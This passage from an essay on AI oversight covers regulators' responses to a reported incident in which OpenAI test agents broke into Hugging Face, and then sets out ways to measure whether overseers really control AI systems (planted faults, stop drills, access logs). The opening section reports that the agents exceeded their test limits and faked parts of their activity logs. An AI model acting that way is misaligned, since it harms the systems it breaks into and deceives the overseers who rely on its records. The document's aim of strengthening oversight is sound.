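The investigation also covered a limited period, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July and Mission Local as 26 June to 13 July. Either period leaves out the May observations, and the shorter one also leaves out the 27 June alert. The investigators therefore had the access and skill to explain the agents' behaviour, but the terms excluded the question of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, which a regulator would most want answered.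 In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it had also withheld information from the investigators, but such a letter, unlike a subpoena, does not compel an answer.

The state laws on incident reporting did not help. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency management agency, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

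When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so the case for deception is now stronger than it looked at Snow's hearing. The condition about catastrophic risk remains hard to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that these laws give a government a report only if such conditions are met, but the government would need a full report to know whether they are met.

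Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The annual audit SB 1047 required would probably have missed an escape that developed over a few weeks, but an auditor might well have asked why OpenAI did not monitor its riskiest tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

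Prosecutors had more power than the reporting agencies. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 August that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month, and California's had done the same by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Prosecutors can use a subpoena to obtain the internal messages that METR and Redwood had agreed to leave alone. But lawyers may not understand what they receive. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams note that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts, and propose a federal body with both.

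Members of Congress have proposed giving outsiders powers they lacked in July. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the Office of Representative Lieu, describes one bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require security audits by government-accredited auditors.

The European Commission can already restrict a model or fine its developer, but it is unclear whether it may do so here. It asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies and preparing formal investigations that might open that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers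 therefore disagreed about whether the Act applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission's strongest powers begin only after the testing stage, when these agents did their damage.

### Why the record is full of failures

Case reports provide very little evidence of how often oversight fails, because parliaments and governments investigate disasters. They don't investigate cases where oversight worked, such as when ministers heeded a legal warning or an engineer persuaded a manufacturer to add a second sensor.

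Reports of disasters that followed ignored warnings cannot show whether oversight nearly always works or nearly always fails. Suppose that overseers find 1,000 serious flaws in a year, that organisations fix 900 of them, and that 10 of the other 100 lead to public disasters. Investigators would write ten reports about ignored warnings. They would also write ten if the organisations had fixed only 100 flaws and 10 of the remaining 900 had led to disasters.

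Italy's case reached the public because an order that takes a popular service offline makes news even if nobody has died. Few people hear of complaints that an authority examines and drops, so publicized interventions can make regulators look bolder than they are in their ordinary work.

Many failures without dramatic consequences also go unexamined. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents at four developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Few of these received nearly as much attention as the Hugging Face breach.

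Anthropic's review is unusual because it started from all the relevant records instead of a known disaster. The company examined 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Nobody had noticed any of the six at the time. The findings are self-reported and cover one kind of test, but they are better evidence of how often such incidents happen, and how often overseers miss them, than another detailed account of a single breach would be.

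Hindsight also distorts the cases, because an investigator who knows how one ended can nearly always find a warning that somebody dismissed. The alert of 27 June looks damning now, but the on-call staff may have seen many similar alerts that came to nothing. If so, letting the test run was an ordinary judgement that turned out badly.

Cases are useful for showing how oversight fails, and one case is enough to disprove a general rule. The events at OpenAI in November 2023 showed that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive does not guarantee control of a company. Comparisons within a case are more persuasive because so much stays the same. Robodebt allows such a comparison because the method was equally unlawful whoever reviewed it. A similar study of OpenAI could compare the alert of 27 June with that of 19 July, when staff did stop the tests. It would require the internal messages from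 both days, which the attorneys general may now be able to obtain.

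## How to measure whether an oversight role controls anything

OpenAI's internal messages would show how staff handled two alerts in one summer. An organisation can regularly test whether its overseers have control, without waiting for a subpoena. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is the right standard, but a single hospital or company has too few serious harms to measure it directly. It can instead measure each of the four steps: access, detection, reporting and action.

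### Access

The best source of data on overseers' access is a log. Each time overseers ask for a document, dataset, interview or test account, they record the date of the request, what they received and when. The basic measure is the share of requests met in full before the decision the overseers were supposed to inform. Suppose the hospital's data unit asks the developer of the urgency model for 30 items before a major update. It receives 27, but three of those arrive after the update goes live, so its access rate is 24 out of 30, or 80%.

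Average waiting times can mislead because they leave out requests that nobody has answered yet. The share of requests met within a fixed period, such as 14 days, avoids this.

The log overstates access if overseers stop asking for things they expect the developer to refuse. An auditor who requests only the published policy will receive 100% of what they requested. Someone other than the overseer should therefore write a standard list of what a competent review needs, and the log should show how much of that list the overseer requested and received. Kim and colleagues offer a starting point, with interview questions for everyone involved in an AI system, from its leaders and designers to the people it affects. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency. A log can also count a mass of useless files as full access, so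 overseers should record whether each item answered their question.

### Planting known faults

A missed flaw leaves no record, so an organisation cannot learn a reviewer's detection rate from the flaws the reviewer found. Airports measure this rate for their screeners with software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the pictures of passengers' bags, usually in 1% to 4% of them, and records whether the screener reports each one. The screener learns immediately that the threat was artificial and then checks the bag again without it.

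The hospital's internal auditors could do the same to the data unit. They might alter the files that the unit checks each month by pushing a group of patients too far down the ranking, deleting some ages, or switching to an unapproved software version. If they plant 40 faults over a year and the unit catches 26, its detection rate is 65%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%, so the unit could be missing anywhere from about 22% to 50% of such faults.

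The auditors can then follow each fault through the later steps. If the unit reports 20 of the 26 and managers act on 13 of those, the end-to-end rate is

(26/40) × (20/26) × (13/20) = 13/40, or 33%,

with an interval from about 20% to 48%. This figure assumes access, because the auditors planted the faults in files that the unit already receives. If the unit gets only 80% of what it needs, and flaws are equally common in the rest, the rate falls to 26%.

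Using about 90 faults would narrow the detection estimate to roughly ten percentage points either way. Showing reliably that training had raised detection from 65% to 80% would take about 135 faults before the training and another 135 after it. Even a unit that catches all 40 faults could still be missing up to 7% of such faults.

Planted faults test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. To estimate how many real flaws reviewers miss, two teams can examine the same system separately and compare lists. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, which suggests that its ten are about half of all the flaws. There would then be about 20 in total, of which the two teams have found 16. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same flaws,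 as they may if they trained together or use the same tools.

### Lessons from airports and hospital software

Airports have used projected images for decades, but a large study has only recently checked whether screeners' scores on them reflect how well they detect real prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored higher on the images also caught more of the real items, and a score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

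However, screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, of which they found 79%. An earlier study had found that about a third of such images looked unrealistic, which can make them too easy to spot. A reviewer who catches 90% of planted faults may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones. The scores are safer to use for comparing reviewers, or the same team at different times.

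Comparing individuals takes a lot of data. Statisticians call a score reliable if differences between people's scores mostly reflect real differences in ability, on a scale from 0 (pure chance) to 1. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For example, if 50 planted faults give a reliability of 0.5, 100 give 0.67 and 200 give 0.8. Buser and colleagues found this formula fitted their data well. Each screener needed about 100 images for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. The hospital's 40 faults can therefore give a rough picture of the whole unit, but would be a poor basis for disciplining one analyst.

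The scores also became less informative over time. By the last half-year, so many screeners were scoring near the maximum that each needed 189 images for the same reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. Recognition was possible because each of the two X-ray systems drew on a library of about 1,000 images, and the airport had to replace only a tenth of them a year. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

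Hospitals in the United States already test software with planted faults. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation that rates hospitals, supplies invented patients and dangerous prescriptions, such as a drug the patient is allergic to. Hospital staff enter these into the prescribing system and record whether it warns them. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) covers results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018. By 2018, allergy warnings worked almost everywhere, but systems caught only a third of the drugs that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis.

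Vendor choice explained only about a tenth of the variation in hospitals' scores. Every leading vendor had at least one customer with a perfect score, so much of the result evidently depended on how each hospital set up and maintained the product. This is direct evidence that a deployer cannot rely on the developer's own validation. There is also some evidence that the test predicts harm. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every five points they gained.

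A passing result can hide many failures. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital's system meets the standard if it warns of at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, so it can miss four in ten and still pass. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* reports that about 88% of hospitals now meet the standard. A hospital's board would learn more from the score for each type of error than from the passing result.

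### False alarms and override rates

A reviewer who objects to everything catches every planted fault, so a detection test must also include cases without faults. The Leapfrog test includes ordinary prescriptions that should not trigger a warning, and disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on them. Buser and colleagues list the lack of usable data on false alarms as a limitation of the airport study.

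Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to tell real problems from noise. The standard measure of this ability is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 65% of faults and wrongly objects to 5% of correct cases has a d′ of about 2.0. Another who catches 80% but objects to 30% of correct cases has a d′ of about 1.4. The second reviewer finds more faults but is worse at telling them apart from correct cases. A hospital might still prefer the second if a missed fault could kill someone and a false alarm costs five minutes.

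False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose an AI system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. The first reviewer catches 13 of them and also raises 49 false alarms, so nearly four in five objections are mistaken. Managers who notice this may start to ignore the reviewer.

Many organisations count only how often reviewers override the system, which is a poor measure of how well they review. The table shows three reviewers who each override the system in 20 of the same 1,000 cases, assuming that every case has one right and one wrong answer.

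| Overrides that correct a real error | Errors missed | Right answers made wrong | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 2%, but the first corrects every error, the second leaves the total number of errors unchanged and the third doubles it. To tell them apart, an independent expert has to judge samples of both the overridden and the accepted cases. Errors among the accepted cases are so rare that finding them takes a lot of checking. A random sample of 100 cases the second reviewer accepted would contain one error on average. Planting faults takes less work and shows how often a reviewer misses errors, while checking the overridden cases shows how many objections were right.

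Kasneci and Kasneci recommend tracking review times, how often reviewers catch planted errors, and override and escalation rates together. They warn that if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the reviewers may not really be checking. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating, for example if it drops from 2% to 0.1% in the month after managers set a target for faster work.

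### Reporting

To measure reporting, the testers list every serious finding in the overseers' original work, with its date, and check whether it appears in the report to the responsible manager, the papers for the board and any public summary. Suppose an auditor makes ten serious findings, of which nine reach the manager, five the board and two the public. The reporting rates are 90%, 50% and 20%, and the largest loss, four findings, is between the manager and the board.

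A finding may also reach the board in a much weaker form. "The model ranks older patients with sepsis too low" can become "performance varies between patient groups". To detect this, two people can rate the severity of both versions without knowing which is which. The testers should also record delays, since a warning is much less useful if it reaches the board after the launch.

Some differences are legitimate, because a board does not need to know about every minor defect and a company may have to remove details that would help an attacker. An outsider who has read the full text can judge whether the cuts were reasonable, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report.

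This comparison misses whatever the overseers never wrote down. Analysts who expect trouble for reporting a problem may mention it in conversation but leave it out of the report, and it will then look from the records as if every finding reached the board. Planted faults can reveal these omissions if the data unit has to note each anomaly in a working file as it appears, because the testers know what was there to find. An anonymous survey can also help. Boeing's internal survey revealed pressure on its certification engineers that official reports would hardly have mentioned.

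### Action, repair times and stop drills

The most informative measure of action counts how the organisation responded to the serious findings that reached somebody with the power to act. For each finding, the testers record whether the organisation changed, delayed or refused the release, restricted its use, repaired the flaw, or did nothing. They should also record who made the decision and whether the overseer's finding prompted it, because the developer may have been planning the same repair anyway.

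Repair times have the same weakness as waiting times. If an organisation repairs four of ten serious flaws in an average of nine days and leaves the other six open for a year, it can truthfully report an average repair time of nine days. The share of serious flaws repaired within 30 days, here 40% at most, is a much fairer measure because it also counts the flaws left open.

In airport security, this step failed after tests had successfully detected weaknesses. *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined what the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did with the results of its own covert tests. Since 2015, TSA inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses in the screening system to a process created to resolve them, but none had been formally resolved by September 2018. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office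 was responsible. GAO attributed the failure partly to a lack of deadlines. According to GAO, the TSA later added some, including one for assigning a "vulnerability owner". The TSA may have given the weaknesses some attention outside the formal process, but nobody could have shown this from the process's records.

When an oversight role has had few serious findings to act on, a stop drill provides evidence of whether it can act. Testers ask the person with shutdown authority to stop the system, preferably at an awkward time such as a Saturday night. They record how long it takes to reach that person, how long the system then keeps running, and whether staff can work without it. A drill can reveal that only an engineer on holiday has the password, or that a second copy of an AI agent keeps running after the first has stopped.

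Tests of an oversight role should also cover how the system restarts after a stop. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a stop protocol in which an independently governed monitor can block an AI system's actions and a named person must authorise its restart. The protocol has a test plan but has not been built. Separating the authority to stop from the authority to restart is still worth copying, because pressure to resume may be strongest in the first hours after a stop.

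Drills that everyone has agreed to show that people can stop a system, but not that anyone would do so with a customer waiting and a manager objecting. A more demanding drill would hold back a real but minor release for two days without telling the product team that it was a test. This would lose the company some money and goodwill, but it would show how managers react to a stop. Only records of real decisions can show what happens when a stop costs millions.

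### Overseers who never refuse

A committee that has approved 50 releases and refused none may approve whatever it receives, or it may be so strict that nobody submits a dangerous release. Aghion and Tirole's warning about counting overrulings implies the second possibility. Both committees would have zero refusals, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

One way to measure an oversight role's control is to count the changes it causes before the formal decision. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises secret surveillance, was known for approving more than 99% of applications. Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge, wrote in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that this figure covered only final applications. The government first submits a draft, the court's lawyers raise questions, and the government may then change or abandon it. In three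 months of 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

The difference is even larger in recent figures. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court changed only eight of 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, or 3%. But it also gives the judiciary's figures for 257 proposed applications, some of them for physical searches only. The court granted 157 as proposed, changed 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely, so 39% were not granted as proposed.

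These figures make it hard to call the court a rubber stamp, but they do not show that it stopped the right applications. Walton conceded that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, can be "a judgment call". The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reduces the room for judgement by listing which changes count. These include a shorter authorisation, a new reporting duty, and a different description of the person or property targeted, but not corrections of typing errors.

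AI developers could keep similar records. They would save each draft of a release decision and count the decision as changed if the final version delayed the launch, reduced the number of users, added a safeguard or required extra monitoring. Two people should classify the changes separately, because the committee will be tempted to take credit for changes it didn't cause.

Changes to drafts won't show the committee's full influence if developers adjust their plans before writing anything down. Outsiders can also retest a random sample of the approved releases. If they find serious flaws in eight out of 20, the committee is weak, however many drafts it changed. If they find none, the committee may be deterring bad releases, or the developers may be careful anyway.

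To separate those two explanations, a company could randomly exempt some minor updates from review, tell the developers beforehand, and have outsiders test both the exempt and the reviewed updates. More flaws in the exempt updates would be evidence of deterrence. Releases that could cause serious harm should not be exempted. For those, the testers can submit a planted case that the committee ought to refuse and see how it responds.

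### Reports on a date and reports on a period

Accountants apply the distinction between design and operating effectiveness in SOC 2 reports, which customers of cloud and software companies often ask for. An accountant examines the company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality, under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the company's description of its system and the design of its controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how well the controls operated over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions.

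At the hospital, a Type 1 report could confirm that a rule requires monthly checks by age group and that the clinical director has the right to suspend the list. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would have to examine what happened in particular months. Suppose the data unit skipped five of the 12 monthly checks. An accountant who sampled one month at random would have a 58% chance of missing the problem, while one who sampled four would have a 7% chance.

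If nothing went wrong during the period a Type 2 report covers, nobody had reason to suspend the list, so the accountant has no example of that control to test. A stop drill can supply one. Like a certificate, the report can also go out of date when the developer replaces the model, unless the same people and procedures dealt with the replacement.

### What political scientists learned about independence

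Political scientists and economists have compared formal independence with actual independence for more than 30 years, mainly at central banks and regulatory agencies. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 0 to 1. The 16 items scored covered the governor's appointment and dismissal, who decides monetary policy, the bank's objectives, and limits on lending to the government.

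Because practice may differ from the law, they also counted how often central bank governors changed. A governor who expects to lose the job for displeasing a minister has little independence, whatever the law provides. In Argentina, governors lasted about a year on average. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor predicted high inflation better. The legal index evidently predicted inflation best where governments followed the law.

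Turnover among central bank governors can also be a misleading measure of their independence. High inflation may cause a governor's dismissal rather than result from it. An obedient governor may also keep the job for decades, so long tenure doesn't prove independence, just as a lack of vetoes doesn't prove weakness.

Research on regulators has produced less agreement. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared 16 agencies in western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. An agency's age and its membership of European networks of regulators also mattered. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2013) used statistical analysis on a larger group of agencies and found that those with more formal independence tended to have more actual independence.

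The findings are compatible because a legal protection can improve the odds across many agencies and still fail in a particular one. Designers of AI oversight roles therefore have good reason to write strong protections, but judging a particular validator still requires evidence of what it can do.

### An index for AI roles

A similar index for AI would give each role two scores, one based on documents and one based on records and tests. It would score each item from 0 to 1.

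| Subject | Formal score, from documents | Actual score, from records and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Job security | Protection from dismissal by the managers under review | Departures in the year after a serious finding, compared with normal turnover |
| Resources | A guaranteed budget and minimum review time | Share of planned reviews completed in full |
| Access | A right to data, systems and staff | Share of a standard list received in time |
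| Detection | Required skills and a duty to test | Share of planted faults caught, adjusted for false alarms |
| Reporting | A direct line to the board and a right to publish | Share of serious findings that reached the board undiluted |
| Action | Power to delay or stop a system | Share of reported flaws fixed in time, and results of stop drills |

The items cover most of what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective reviewer, but they measure good intentions only indirectly, through what the reviewer reports. The reviewer's pay relative to the chief executive's could be added where it is public, as Ellul and Yerramilli included relative pay in their index for banks.

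The formal score can be an average, because a weak budget rule does not cancel a strong right of access. The actual score should be the product of its four steps, as in the formula for the chance of a fix. A validator who scores 0.9 on access, detection and reporting but 0.1 on action has an average of 0.7 and a product of 0.07, and the product is much closer to the share of flaws that get fixed. Job security and resources help explain the result, so they should be reported beside the product.

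A high formal score with a low actual score suggests the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. The opposite can occur when a respected validator has no formal powers but persuades everyone. That control is real, but it may disappear when the validator leaves.

Shariff's proposed score would draw on decision logs, maps of whom staff consult, and structured interviews. The interviews could reveal a validator whom staff respect but no policy mentions. Shariff would accept a score only after business, technical and governance staff had each confirmed it. This guards against one department's bias, but it would also let any of the three groups block an unflattering result.

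No index of this kind has been tested on AI roles, and the weights would be arbitrary at first. Central bank researchers could check their indices against decades of inflation data from dozens of countries. Until AI researchers have comparable data, organisations should publish the score for each item alongside any total, so that readers can see whether a total of 0.3 comes from poor access or from managers who ignore reports.

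### Gaming, cost and who should run the tests

People adapt to any measure that affects their pay or reputation. Reviewers with a target for overrides can override trivial cases, and managers with a target for repair times can reclassify serious flaws as minor. A unit that learns the style of the planted faults can look for those and neglect everything else. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Testers can make this harder by changing the faults often, basing new ones on real incidents, and keeping the list from anyone who might pass it on. They should also compare the scores with real flaws found later, as Buser and colleagues did with covert tests.

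If the data unit misses a planted fault, a false figure could end up in a decision about real patients. The testers therefore need a sealed list of every fault and one person responsible for removing any that nobody catches. Invented patients could distract doctors from real ones in the emergency department, so the testers should test doctors in a simulated shift, using a copy of the patient list. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. The board should approve the programme to protect the testers if a manager accuses them of falsifying records.

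Neither the people under test nor the managers whose response is part of the test should design the test faults or score the results. GAO found quality problems in the covert tests that TSA officials ran at their own airports, while the results from the agency's separate inspection office were generally sound. The TSA then concluded from its own review that the results collected by airport staff and by headquarters were both too unreliable for national analysis, and it designed a new programme. This suggests that using testers who are independent of the people under test helps, but that the tests also need a consistent method.

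The Leapfrog test is a cheaper compromise. Outside experts write the cases and set the scoring, while the hospital enters the cases and reports the outcome. Most hospitals finish in two to three hours, and the limit is six. The time limit and the harmless prescriptions deter cheating, and the organisers disqualify fewer than 1% of hospitals a year. A hospital could still misreport a missing warning, and the low disqualification rate could mean either that cheating is rare or that the checks seldom catch it. Random visits to repeat part of the test, like the repeat readings in Gujarat, would help show which is true.

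Tests of an AI oversight role would take longer because each fault has to pass through several people. If it takes three hours to design, plant and follow one fault, 40 faults would take 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. Hospitals that use the same model could share a library of faults, as long as staff do not share the answers. A small clinic might manage only an access log and one stop drill a year, but it would learn more from these than from a policy document.

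An outside auditor or a public body should run the tests at frontier AI developers, because the stakes are higher there and internal auditors depend on the company. The six White House signatories are due to hire auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could begin with access logs and stop drills, since neither requires a long history of records.

### A year of tests at the hospital

Suppose the hospital runs the whole programme for a year, with internal audit in charge and a neighbouring hospital supplying the faults. The access log shows the 80% described above. Most of the missing items concern how the developer tested the model on older patients.

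The data unit caught 26 of the 40 planted faults, or 65%. When the auditors sorted the faults by type, they found that the unit had caught only 4 of the 12 involving older patients without a fever, compared with 22 of the other 28. A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. The average therefore hid a detection rate of 33% for the patients most likely to come to harm. The missing documents may partly explain this low rate.

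Of the 20 faults that the unit reported, seven led to no action. The records show that the AI lead in the quality office, who cannot suspend the list, received five of those seven reports and put them on the agenda for the next monthly meeting. The clinical director received the other 15 of the 20 reports and acted on 13.

The stop drill takes place at 3 a.m., when the department is quiet. The director on call agrees within four minutes to suspend the list, but the software keeps ranking patients for another 50 minutes because only the developer's helpline can switch it off and nobody on the night shift has the number. The nurses then rank patients by hand without difficulty. The drill shows that the contract is a bigger problem than giving up the list, which the hospital had assumed would be the hard part.

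The hospital can now compare remedies. If training and better documents enabled the unit to catch all 12 faults involving older patients, it would catch 34 of the 40 faults. At the present rates of reporting and action, 17 of the 40 (43%) would then be fixed. If the unit instead sent every report straight to the clinical director, and the director acted on the five that had stalled, 18 (45%) would be fixed. The second remedy only requires changing where reports are sent, but the first is still necessary because its extra fixes would concern the patients whom the model endangers most.

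If the hospital planted another 40 faults the following year, it could not reliably distinguish an end-to-end rate of 45% from the original 33%. It would have to combine several years of results or plant more faults. But it can check within weeks whether the reports are reaching the director, and it can repeat the stop drill as soon as the night shift has its own switch.
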